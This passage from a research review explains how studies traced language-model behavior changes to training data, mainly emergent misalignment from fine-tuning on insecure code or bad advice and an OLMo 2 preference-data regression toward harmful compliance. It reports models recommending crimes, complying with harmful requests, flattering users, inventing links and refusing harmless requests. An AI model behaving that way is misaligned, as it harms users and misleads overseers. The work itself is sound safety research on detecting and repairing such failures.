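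The four kinds of arithmetic data ranked in the same order by the damage from removing them as by their share of the most helpful blocks. With only four kinds, this would happen by chance 1 time in 24. Still, the two measurements are very different, since one covers 100 steps with 1% of blocks removed and the other covers eight passes without an entire kind of data.

Training before the interval also mattered. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86M model on web text and another on code, with no arithmetic data in either set, and then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The code-pretrained model solved 130 problems, compared with 26 for the other. MAGIC worked very well on short windows within both arithmetic phases, with an LDS above 0.99. But it takes the starting weights as given, so its scores could not show that earlier training had caused the gap.

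### How the measure changes the date

The date of a skill depends on what counts as having it. The 152M model's results allow at least three answers:

| Requirement | When the model first meets it |
|---|---|
| Solves at least one test problem | Between steps 1,510 and 2,114 |
| Solves half of them | Between steps 2,718 and 4,530 |
| Solves all 200 | Between steps 4,530 and 30,200 |

These dates assume that the score rose steadily between checkpoints. Each requirement would send a bisection to different batches.

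The loss can give a still earlier date, because it improves whenever the right digits become more likely, even if the final answer is wrong. Steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden jump in complete solutions. Suppose a solution has six digits and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. It solves about 3 of 200 problems at 50% per digit, 52 at 80%, and 147 at 95%.

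Lee and colleagues saw this difference within the windows they checked, where the loss fell but the number of solved problems changed by no more than a few. MAGIC's scores explain the fall in loss. The large rise in solved problems came later, so a high LDS for the loss doesn't show that the same blocks caused that rise. The deletion test is better evidence on that point because it counted solved problems.

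Chen, Luo and Pan tracked how much induction heads attended to the right earlier token and how much the correct token's score dropped when they disabled the head. Both measures rose over the same period and responded in the same way when they changed the data.

The wording of the test can matter even more. Lee and colleagues gave their models other arithmetic problems, within the range covered in training, in several formats. The models solved up to 99% of the problems written in symbols or in the verbal style of the training data, but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. A bisection that used the English version would not have found a point in training when the skill appeared.

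## Emergent misalignment: a small change that still needed explaining

In the last two sections, researchers had to search through long stretches of training and very large numbers of weights. Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether a change is still hard to explain when there is less to search. Researchers know when the change happened and which data caused it, and they can produce it with a very small change to the weights.

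Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming answers with security flaws. Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that a model trained this way starts praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked about things other than code. Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% on a broader set of 48, so rates from different tests are not comparable.

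### The data that causes it

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and the bad behavior largely disappeared. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the behavior, and the apparent intent behind them seemed to matter.

The effect also occurs outside code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to questions in eight areas, such as health and personal finance. Fine-tuning on any of the wrong sets caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on the correct sets did not. One model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

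Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this comparison on four open models, using medical, legal and security advice. After training on harmful advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. After training on good advice from the same areas, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240. The good advice served as a control, like the medical placebo in the first section, so the results are strong evidence that the quality of the advice caused the difference.

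A developer can also repair the model without explaining the change any further. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps on secure code, which reduced its misalignment rate to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But none of this explains why training a model on wrong answers about cars would lead it to recommend robbery.

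### Reading a very small weight change

Fine-tuning does not have to change all of a model's weights. In a method called LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts a small addition to them, called an adapter. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes a weight matrix W using two lists of numbers, a and b:

```
new W      = W + b aᵀ
new output = W x + b × (a · x)
```

Here x is the input to the matrix. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, the adapter has 10,240 numbers, compared with 26 million in the matrix. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix. They also found that models with as few as 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

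The 10,240 numbers would fit on about 20 printed pages. The formula shows that the more the input resembles a, the more of the pattern b the adapter adds to the output. But neither list of numbers is labeled, and researchers can't tell that adding b will make a model recommend crimes until they run the model.

According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) did this with a similar model. They calculated the average difference between its internal activity during aligned and misaligned answers. Adding that difference to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them behave better. They learned this by comparing and then changing the model's activity, and the adapter's small size mainly gave them a simpler model to study.

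### Finding features that changed

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Researchers often describe these lists as combinations of features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept or style. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of such patterns and approximates each list with only a few of them:

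```
activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ
```

The patterns d₁ to dₘ are the same for all text, while the strengths z₁ to zₘ change from token to token and are mostly zero. To name a feature, researchers usually read the passages in which it is strongest.

Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. This is a form of model diffing. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of one feature's pattern to the activations while the model writes its answer:

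```
steered activations = activations + α × dₖ
```

A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative one suppresses it. Since changing a feature too much produces nonsense, the researchers chose α so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects. Strengthening these made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

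The researchers called the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to prompts that ask a model to play a character as a way around its rules. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

Tracking the toxic persona feature could also alert a developer to a change before the behavioral test did, as tracking the loss could in the arithmetic study. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

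### Strengthening and suppressing them

Vetter and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their four open models. They selected features that had changed and whose descriptions seemed relevant, then strengthened them one at a time in models without misalignment. The table compares the results with the highest rate that fine-tuning produced in any of the three advice areas.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
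|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 features each, chosen at random from the group that had changed most. These features produced misaligned answers at average rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones, so steering with just any changed feature was not enough to produce the higher rates. How much a feature had changed also did not predict how much misalignment it caused. The researchers could use the diff to find candidates, but they needed the steering tests to identify which ones mattered.

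Suppressing one feature in Gemma 2 lowered the model's misalignment rate to about 1% in all three areas. In Llama, the researchers strengthened a feature related to the assistant's role that fine-tuning had weakened, which cut the misalignment rate after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

But suppressing the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it. A feature can be sufficient to cause bad behavior without being what causes it in a fine-tuned model.

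### Blocking the carrier during training

Steering a finished model doesn't show whether the misalignment needed those features to develop. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, and the directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped substantially.

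Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run that normally causes misalignment, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model at five increasing strengths gave rates of 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while adding a random direction had no effect. In a model that was already misaligned, removing the directions eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The directions seem to matter more for starting the behavior than for sustaining it, although removal may also work less well on a model that has already been fine-tuned.

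The result is less specific than it looks, because with the directions removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice it was training on. Nadaf points out that the score for narrow learning came from the same alignment ratings, so it would fall whenever answers improved. Still, the procedure may have stopped the model from playing any kind of bad adviser, in which case the result would do little to explain why the effects of narrow training spread. The random directions may also have carried much less of the model's normal activity. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), blocking a fixed set of features during fine-tuning also reduced emergent misalignment, by up to 95% across six domains.

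Nadaf also looked for the same directions in the weights. They made up only 0.3% of the total weight change in a fine-tuned model, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. Blocking weight updates along these directions during training left misalignment almost unchanged (26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it). The weights evidently affect the activations in a less direct way. An engineer who looked for the directions in the weight difference would have dismissed them as negligible.

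### Crosscoders

Wang and colleagues used a dictionary made before fine-tuning, which may not contain a pattern that fine-tuning creates. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary from both models. Each feature has a single strength but two patterns, one for each model, and researchers compare the lengths of the two:

```
share of model A = length in A / (length in A + length in B)
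```

A share near 0.5 means both models have the feature, and a share near 0 or 1 means it belongs mainly to one of them.

Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. They are trained to reproduce all activations as accurately as possible, so they use most of their capacity on common features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that might differ between the two models. It also adds a training penalty for errors in predicting the difference between the models' activations.

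They tested this method on ten fine-tuned models, some trained on bad advice and others trained to believe false facts or hide a secret word. For each model, they steered with the three highest-ranked features. For most models, only the top feature had a causal effect.

The models with emergent misalignment were an exception in having two causal features. One increased harmful answers, even in the original model. Strengthening the other made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them comply with harmful ones. Three candidates are far easier to check than the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues tested, but researchers still need the steering test to know which ones affect the model's behavior.

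### Differences that the method creates

One objection to crosscoders is that their training can create apparent differences between models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small change to the training formula determined whether a crosscoder found features exclusive to one model. It found some when the formula penalized the lengths of a feature's two patterns separately, but none when the formula penalized their combined length.

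The exclusive features were also active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. In tests on artificial data whose true features were known, the same difference in frequency appeared when the dictionary was small (1,024 entries for 700 true features) but not when it was large (4,096 entries for 450). A shared feature helps to reproduce both models, so an exclusive feature has to be active more often to be included in a small dictionary. Reducing the penalty on some shared features narrowed the gap.

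Kassem and colleagues answered the objection by running their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every feature the method was free to assign to one model had a share between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a causal effect. So the method does not find differences between identical models. It could still misdescribe a real difference, for example by splitting one feature into two, and this test can't detect that. Steering is the better safeguard, because a feature that exists only in the dictionary is unlikely to change behavior consistently.

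Feature names are open to a similar objection. Shi and colleagues cite a study of BERT, an older language model, in which people looked for a common theme in the sentences that most activated a given direction. They found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and for 82% of random directions, so a name like "toxic persona" could be misleading even if the feature is real. Vetter and colleagues' random control is somewhat reassuring. They chose features partly by their descriptions, and the chosen features caused misalignment much more often than random ones, so the descriptions carried some information.

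Researchers who only want to know how a model's behavior changed may not need to look inside it. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts from a Qwen model before and after it was trained on risky financial advice. They had a language model compare the answers, and separately analyzed the text with a sparse autoencoder. Both methods revealed the harmful advice, but only the language model comparison showed that the answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

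Neither method identifies what inside the Qwen model produces the behavior, and both depend on the behavior showing up in the answers. They failed on another model, trained to assume that its user was a woman, because its answers almost never revealed this assumption.

### Why bad advice strengthens these features

The steering tests show that certain features can cause the misalignment, but not why training on bad advice strengthens them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more active raises the probability of bad advice about cars, which lowers the training loss. But the same character would also give malicious answers on other subjects, such as robbing banks.

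Some evidence fits this account. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so the model could not have copied a malicious attitude from example text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried several learning schedules, but no run produced a model that fitted the bad data equally well and behaved clearly better in general.

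Minegishi and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues summarize, give a geometric explanation. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and strengthening one also strengthens its neighbors. For example, if a feature for insecure code has an overlap of 0.3 with a harmful feature, raising the first by 1 adds 0.3 in the direction of the second. In five models, data that caused misalignment had features closer to harmful ones than data that did not.

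They also retrained Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the data closest to toxic features reduced the number of misaligned outputs from 87 to 57. This worked better than removing a random half, but about as well as letting a language model choose what to remove. The closest half may have contained more of the insecure code, which a language model could recognize without any information about overlap. The test supports using overlap to filter data (other researchers have also used emergent misalignment to check data filters), but it is weaker evidence that overlap causes the misalignment.

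Nadaf looked for the effect of intent in the first training step. On average, the update from insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers more strongly than the update from the same code labeled as educational. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both updates shared, and the update from ordinary chat text pushed slightly more in that direction than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, and those trained on insecure code did so 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. So this model did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues found, and may have shown the reverse.

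Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the features back to the kind of text that might have created them. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories and character descriptions involving villains and domination. They turned these documents into questions and answers for fine-tuning. When the answers kept the human authors' content and tone, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, from a model that gave incoherent answers a third of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, Gemma 3's misalignment rate reached 10.4%, and less than 10% of its answers were incoherent. Similar pairs based on random documents led to a rate of 4.0%.

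The subject matter therefore contributed to the effect but was not enough to cause it on its own. The effect may also depend on the question-and-answer format, or on something about text written by a language model. Vetter and colleagues propose separating these possibilities by having people write both the questions and the answers on the same subjects.

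## A harmful side effect traced to preference data

The researchers in the last section caused emergent misalignment on purpose, so they knew from the start which data had caused it. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, picked up an unplanned harmful habit in ordinary training. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced much of the habit to a set of training examples. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

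### What the two checkpoints showed

Ai2 publishes a checkpoint of OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training. After SFT, the 7B model refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it often complied with them if they came with an instruction about how to write the answer, such as a word limit, but still refused them without one.

Xiao and Aranguri measured this on 120 such requests from a public collection of real chats. They generated 100 answers to each and used a language model to judge which were harmful. For one request, adding a word limit raised the DPO checkpoint's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 95%, while the SFT checkpoint's rate stayed at 0%.

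A general safety test would barely have detected the change. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on these models, lists the 7B model's average safety score as 94.6 after SFT and 93.7 after DPO. Someone who ran a bisection with that score might not have seen a change large enough to be worth dating.

With the right test, the date is easy to find, but it leaves every preference pair in the DPO stage as a suspect. Xiao and Aranguri give the number as 378,000. At a minute per pair, reading them all would take one person about three years of full-time work. (Ai2's report lists 366,700 prompts for the 7B model and 377,700 for the 13B, so the two researchers may have used the 13B model's data. Their comparisons would still be fair, because they also retrained on the unmodified set, but some of the pairs might not be ones that the released 7B model saw.)

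### Matching the change to the pairs

The method describes the change in behavior and each training pair in the same terms, then looks for pairs that resemble the change.

To build a probe for the behavior, Xiao and Aranguri had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests and added one to three writing instructions to each. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful answers only from the DPO checkpoint and only with the instructions present. For each request, they ran the SFT checkpoint's refusal and the DPO checkpoint's harmful answer through the SFT checkpoint and averaged its activations over the tokens of each answer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a list of numbers, or vector, that describes the change. The probe, b, is the average of the 150 vectors.

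Each training pair gets a vector in the same way, from its accepted and rejected answers. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

```
b     = average of [activations(DPO answer) − activations(SFT answer)]
d     = activations(accepted answer) − activations(rejected answer)
score = (b · d) / (|b| × |d|)
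```

Suppose the activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and b were (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Three invented pairs would score as follows.

| Pair | Accepted | Rejected | Difference d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 5) | (2, 2) | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 |
| B | (5, 1) | (1, 4) | (4, −3) | (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 |
| C | (1, 3) | (6, 3) | (−5, 0) | (−15 + 0) / 25 = −0.6 |

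Pair A is the most likely source of the behavior. Pair C should push the model away from the behavior, and swapping the pair's labels would change its score to 0.6. The score does not depend on the length of d, so a pair whose answers barely differ can rank as high as one whose answers differ greatly.

In the real data, the scores ranged from 0.59 to −0.63. Most of the top-ranked pairs were responses to harmful or sexually explicit requests, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. In these pairs, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the refusal was the accepted answer.

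The ranking only measures resemblance, because the calculation doesn't track what DPO did with any pair. The probe itself does seem to capture this particular behavior rather than harmful compliance in general. Steering the SFT checkpoint with it led the model to comply with harmful requests that had a writing instruction, but changed almost nothing for requests without one.

### Retraining on edited data

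To test the suspected causes, Xiao and Aranguri returned to the SFT checkpoint and repeated DPO with edited data. The reductions below are relative to a run on the unedited data.

| Edit | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable loss in math or instruction following, slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% | Small loss in math, slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
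| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four models | 84% | No significant loss in math |

The first edit is the clearest test. The researchers removed the pairs the probe had flagged, which made up 8% of the data. In a separate run, they removed the same number of pairs at random to measure the effect of training on less data. Removing the flagged pairs had a larger effect than removing random ones, so the flagged pairs contributed to the behavior.

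Swapping the labels had a larger effect, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The swap not only stops training the model to comply but also trains it to refuse, and thousands of extra examples of refusing harmful requests would probably make a model refuse more often whatever caused the problem.

The dataset's answers came from 20 language models, and the third edit dropped every pair that included an answer from any of four of them. Xiao and Aranguri chose the four models whose accepted answers appeared most often among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. If the 20 models appeared equally often, this would remove about 37% of the dataset, so some of the larger reduction may come from removing far more pairs. They tried four ranking methods, and each produced a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant that compares each pair with the 150 behavior vectors one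 at a time and keeps the best match. The 84% reduction therefore appears to be the best of four results, and it would be unwise to conclude that those four models were uniquely responsible.

The researchers compared the probe with two other ways of ranking pairs. In one, a language model rated how toxic each answer was, and the researchers ranked pairs by the difference in rating between the accepted and rejected answers. The other compared each pair's gradient with the gradients from examples of the harmful behavior. Removing the highest-ranked pairs on either list also reduced the behavior. The probe did best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better than the probe when they removed the smallest number tested.

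Ranking the whole dataset took about $30 of computing with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language-model judge. The $30 excludes building the probe, which meant generating and rating 3.2 million answers, over four times as many as the judge rated in the dataset. Two checkpoints each answered 8,000 requests 100 times with instructions and 100 times without. The gradient method used the same 150 requests as the probe, so it shares that cost, but the judge did not need them. The probe is much cheaper only for someone who already has examples of the behavior.

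*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) supports the general approach. It found that simple probes performed about as well as more complex attribution methods and ran more than ten times faster, both on emergent misalignment and on real post-training data.

### Whether the labels were wrong

Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to the ten-line diff in ordinary software. A developer can read the top-ranked pairs, see that the compliant answer was marked as better, and understand why the model learned to comply.

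Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the dataset contains systematically mislabeled pairs. But many of the labels may have been correct under the labeling rules in Ai2's report. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average became the accepted one, and the rejected one was chosen at random from the rest. None of the four ratings concerned harm. An answer that kept to a word limit could earn instruction-following points that a refusal could not.

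If so, the cause is the earlier choice of ratings, and Ai2 could correct it before building its next dataset. This is a guess, and it has to be consistent with the pairs at the bottom of the list, where refusals won under the same ratings. Ai2 could test it by having GPT-4o rate the same answers again with harmlessness included, then repeating DPO with the new labels.

The behavior also appears in the 32B model, where it is stronger. Ai2 made that model's preference data by the same method, so the problem probably comes from the method rather than an accident of one run.

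Removing 30,000 pairs still left more than a third of the harmful answers. Some of these may be due to pairs just below the cutoff, and some to harmless pairs that reward a model for obeying instructions about format. A probe built from harmful answers could easily miss those harmless pairs. A probe built from other requests would also rank the pairs differently.

The experiment also doesn't explain why a word limit stops the model from refusing. The steering check shows that a certain change in the SFT checkpoint's activations is enough to produce the behavior, but it doesn't show that the DPO checkpoint produces it the same way. The model may have learned to comply with harmful requests that include a writing instruction directly from pairs that contained both. Yet when the judge rated answers for instruction following as well as toxicity, its list worked no better than the one based on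 toxicity alone.

### Predicting side effects before training

Xiao and Aranguri had to know about the behavior before they could build a probe for it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such changes from the data alone. Most of their experiments used Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 made for its newer Olmo 3 models.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on a model that had finished SFT, and grouped features that are often active together. For each pair of accepted and rejected answers, a feature counts as +1 if it is active in more than 1% of the tokens of the accepted answer but not of the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The group's score for that pair is the average over its features. If two of a group's four features pass the 1% threshold only in the accepted answer, one only in the rejected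 answer and one in both, the score is (1 + 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. A positive average score over many pairs predicts that DPO will strengthen that group.

Accepted answers may be longer than rejected ones, which would raise many scores at once. The researchers therefore sorted the pairs by topic and compared each topic's scores with those of all other pairs. They kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

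After running DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared the model's answers before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different feature groups changed (R² of 0.9), and 58% for changes tied to a particular kind of prompt (R² of 0.58). The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so these figures don't show how well the method would predict answers to unfamiliar prompts.

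One prediction was that DPO would weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, and it did. The same happened in three other models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights and was trained on a different preference dataset. But DPO also had the benefit of making the models refuse fewer harmless requests. A developer who removes every preference pair that discourages refusal could lose that benefit, which is consistent with the slight rise in needless refusals in the OLMo 2 experiment.

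The most reliable repair was reward shaping, which changes the score that training maximizes:

```
new reward = reward − λ × (how strongly the answer shows a concept)
```

A positive λ discourages the concept, and a negative one encourages it. Across the four models, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Bhalla and colleagues point out that filtering can only prevent a model from learning something, while reward shaping can teach it the opposite. In OLMo 2, swapping labels had the same advantage over removing pairs.

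They also tested the repairs on a planted habit, by making about 5% of the training answers mention goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of tests, and the repairs greatly reduced this. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the method could also identify the planted habit. In the paper's version of the test, however, the researchers already knew about the habit and built their detector from separate examples of it, so the test is better evidence that the repairs work than that the method can discover unknown habits.

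In a further experiment, some probes built to detect one kind of formatting, such as bold text, responded to heavy formatting in general. Removing the text they flagged also reduced tables and emojis. The OLMo 2 probe could likewise be detecting something broader than harmful compliance. If so, the 63% reduction could not be attributed to that concept alone.

### Behaviors nobody had thought to test

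The prompt-specific predictions revealed three odd changes after DPO that a standard evaluation would probably have missed. The model flattered users who sent it pseudo-profound ideas about physics, although its scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed. It gave more links when people asked for help with sensitive subjects, and nearly all of them were invented. It also became more willing to write one crude and very specific kind of fan fiction.

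Finding the responsible pairs did not make these behaviors easy to remove. The best repair for each behavior reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links, which still did not return to their earlier level.

Such searches depend on what the developer publishes. Ai2 (2026) notes that Goodfire needed the individual preference pairs, the checkpoints between stages and the training recipe. Ai2 claims only that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" in safety to particular examples.

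The fan fiction suggests why a search of one stage's data may be incomplete. After the researchers removed the matching examples from the DPO data, DPO still strengthened the behavior somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. They argue that the model had already learned to write such stories, and that other DPO examples, perhaps ones that encouraged fan fiction in general, brought the behavior out. They did not test this by retraining from before SFT without those stories. If they are right, the DPO stage resembles the Linux disk commit, which exposed an existing fault.

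## Assistant habits that removing data did not remove

With OLMo 2, removing 8% of the preference data cut a harmful habit by more than half. In a 2026 project supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, Rosser and Lee tried the same approach on the model's successor, Olmo 3 7B. They studied seven habits that the model shows after supervised fine-tuning, so they knew which training stage to examine, and for some habits they could easily identify the kind of examples likely to be responsible. But removing the suspected examples usually had no more effect than removing examples at random.

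### Seven habits and four ways to rank the data

Repeating Ai2's full SFT for every test would have cost too much, so Rosser and Lee used a shortened version. They started from the checkpoint Ai2 saved after mid-training and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's data with the same mix of categories.

The seven habits were using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning politically liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests and suggesting an alternative. For each habit, the researchers wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

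They then ranked all 25,000 examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, using four kinds of methods:

- A probe learned to tell the activations of answers with the habit from those of answers without it, and then scored each training example.
- A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and rated how much it might encourage the habit, even indirectly.
- An activation method, adapted from Goodfire's, compared how SFT had changed the model's activations on the test questions and on each example.
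- A gradient method called EK-FAC approximated the kind of influence formula described earlier for induction heads.

### What removing the examples did

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of examples on each list, retrained from the same checkpoint, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of examples at random. For most habits, none of the methods clearly beat random removal. The probe seemed to succeed with ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone badly overall, producing a model that scored like the original checkpoint on all the other habits too.

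Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". It is therefore especially surprising that the model told users their feelings were valid just as often after the researchers removed 2,500 examples chosen for this habit.

For bold text, they could skip the ranking and delete every pair of asterisks, the usual code for bold, from the training data. The retrained model used bold in as many answers as before, so it didn't need examples of bold text at this stage to develop the habit. Other formatting, such as lists and headings, presumably stayed in the data and may have encouraged bold text indirectly.

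When the model was trained on coding problems alone, six of the seven habits still appeared, though the habits of using bold text and validating feelings were weaker. Coding problems contain few political questions or distressed users, so the model is very unlikely to have copied these habits from the answers.

Refusal was the exception in both kinds of test. Removing the examples that the probe or the language model ranked highest reduced it, and training on coding problems alone did not produce it. Refusal came back when the researchers added the top-ranked 25% of examples to the coding problems.

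Habits tied to a recognizable kind of request may be easier to remove. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such habit in Tülu 3, an earlier model from Ai2. Its SFT data included about 250 examples that corrected false claims about inventions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. After training, the model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training with fewer of these examples, or adding examples that accepted true claims, reduced the false denials.

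### A control in which the methods worked

The ranking methods might have been bad at finding the right examples. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary chats. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
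| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0% |

The language model and the probe worked well, so useless methods can't explain the failures on Olmo's habits. EK-FAC did little better than chance, even though it removed more risky examples than the activation method. It may therefore matter which risky examples remain, as well as how many.

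The control was an easier problem, however, because half the data was bad and all the bad data came from one recognizable source. It doesn't show that the methods could find 50 scattered examples among 25,000.

### Limits of the shortened run

The shortened training produced a poor chatbot, which gave a usable answer to 49% of the test questions, compared with 98% for Ai2's published SFT model and 14.5% for the checkpoint before SFT. Models with lower scores for a habit often gave fewer usable answers too, so a lower score may only mean that the model was worse at answering questions. With 100 questions per habit, a small reduction in a habit would also be easy to miss.

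A short run may also favor habits the model already has. Ai2's full SFT used about a hundred times as much data and trained all the weights, so particular examples could matter more there. The study shows that removing data can fail to remove a habit even when the stage is known, but it doesn't show how often this happens in full-scale training.

### When any of several causes is enough

Removing a real cause sometimes changes nothing, as with the two batches in the one-weight model from the first section. Suppose SFT data consists of coding, science and general chat, and training on any one of these is enough to make a model present both sides of an issue. If a developer removes one of them and retrains, the model will still have the habit, although removing all three would eliminate it.

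Most attribution methods estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data, so in such a case they would correctly give every example a score near zero. Training on one part alone is a better test here, because it shows whether that part is enough to produce the habits. Rosser and Lee's coding-only run produced them, and so did a run on reasoning and science problems alone.

In another test, they removed more and more of the data and measured how often the model presented both sides. The habit declined at about the same rate whether they removed the examples the language model had ranked highest or random ones. For this habit, the amount of data seems to have mattered more than which examples it contained.

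### A character the model could already play

Training on coding problems was enough to make a model validate people's feelings. Rosser and Lee's preferred explanation is that the model could already play an assistant with these habits before SFT, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work bring out this character.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general version of this idea, which resembles Wang and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment. In this account, a model learns characters, or personas, in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Training on an answer strengthens the traits of the sort of character who would give it, including traits the answer doesn't show.

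A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model can write as a careful assistant or as a casual forum user. The assistant presents both sides in 60% of political answers and the forum user in 10%. Before SFT, the assistant has a probability of 20%, so the model presents both sides 20% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). Suppose also that a tidy answer to a coding problem is four times as likely to come from the assistant, and that training updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

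```
odds of assistant after n coding answers = (0.2 / 0.8) × 4ⁿ
```

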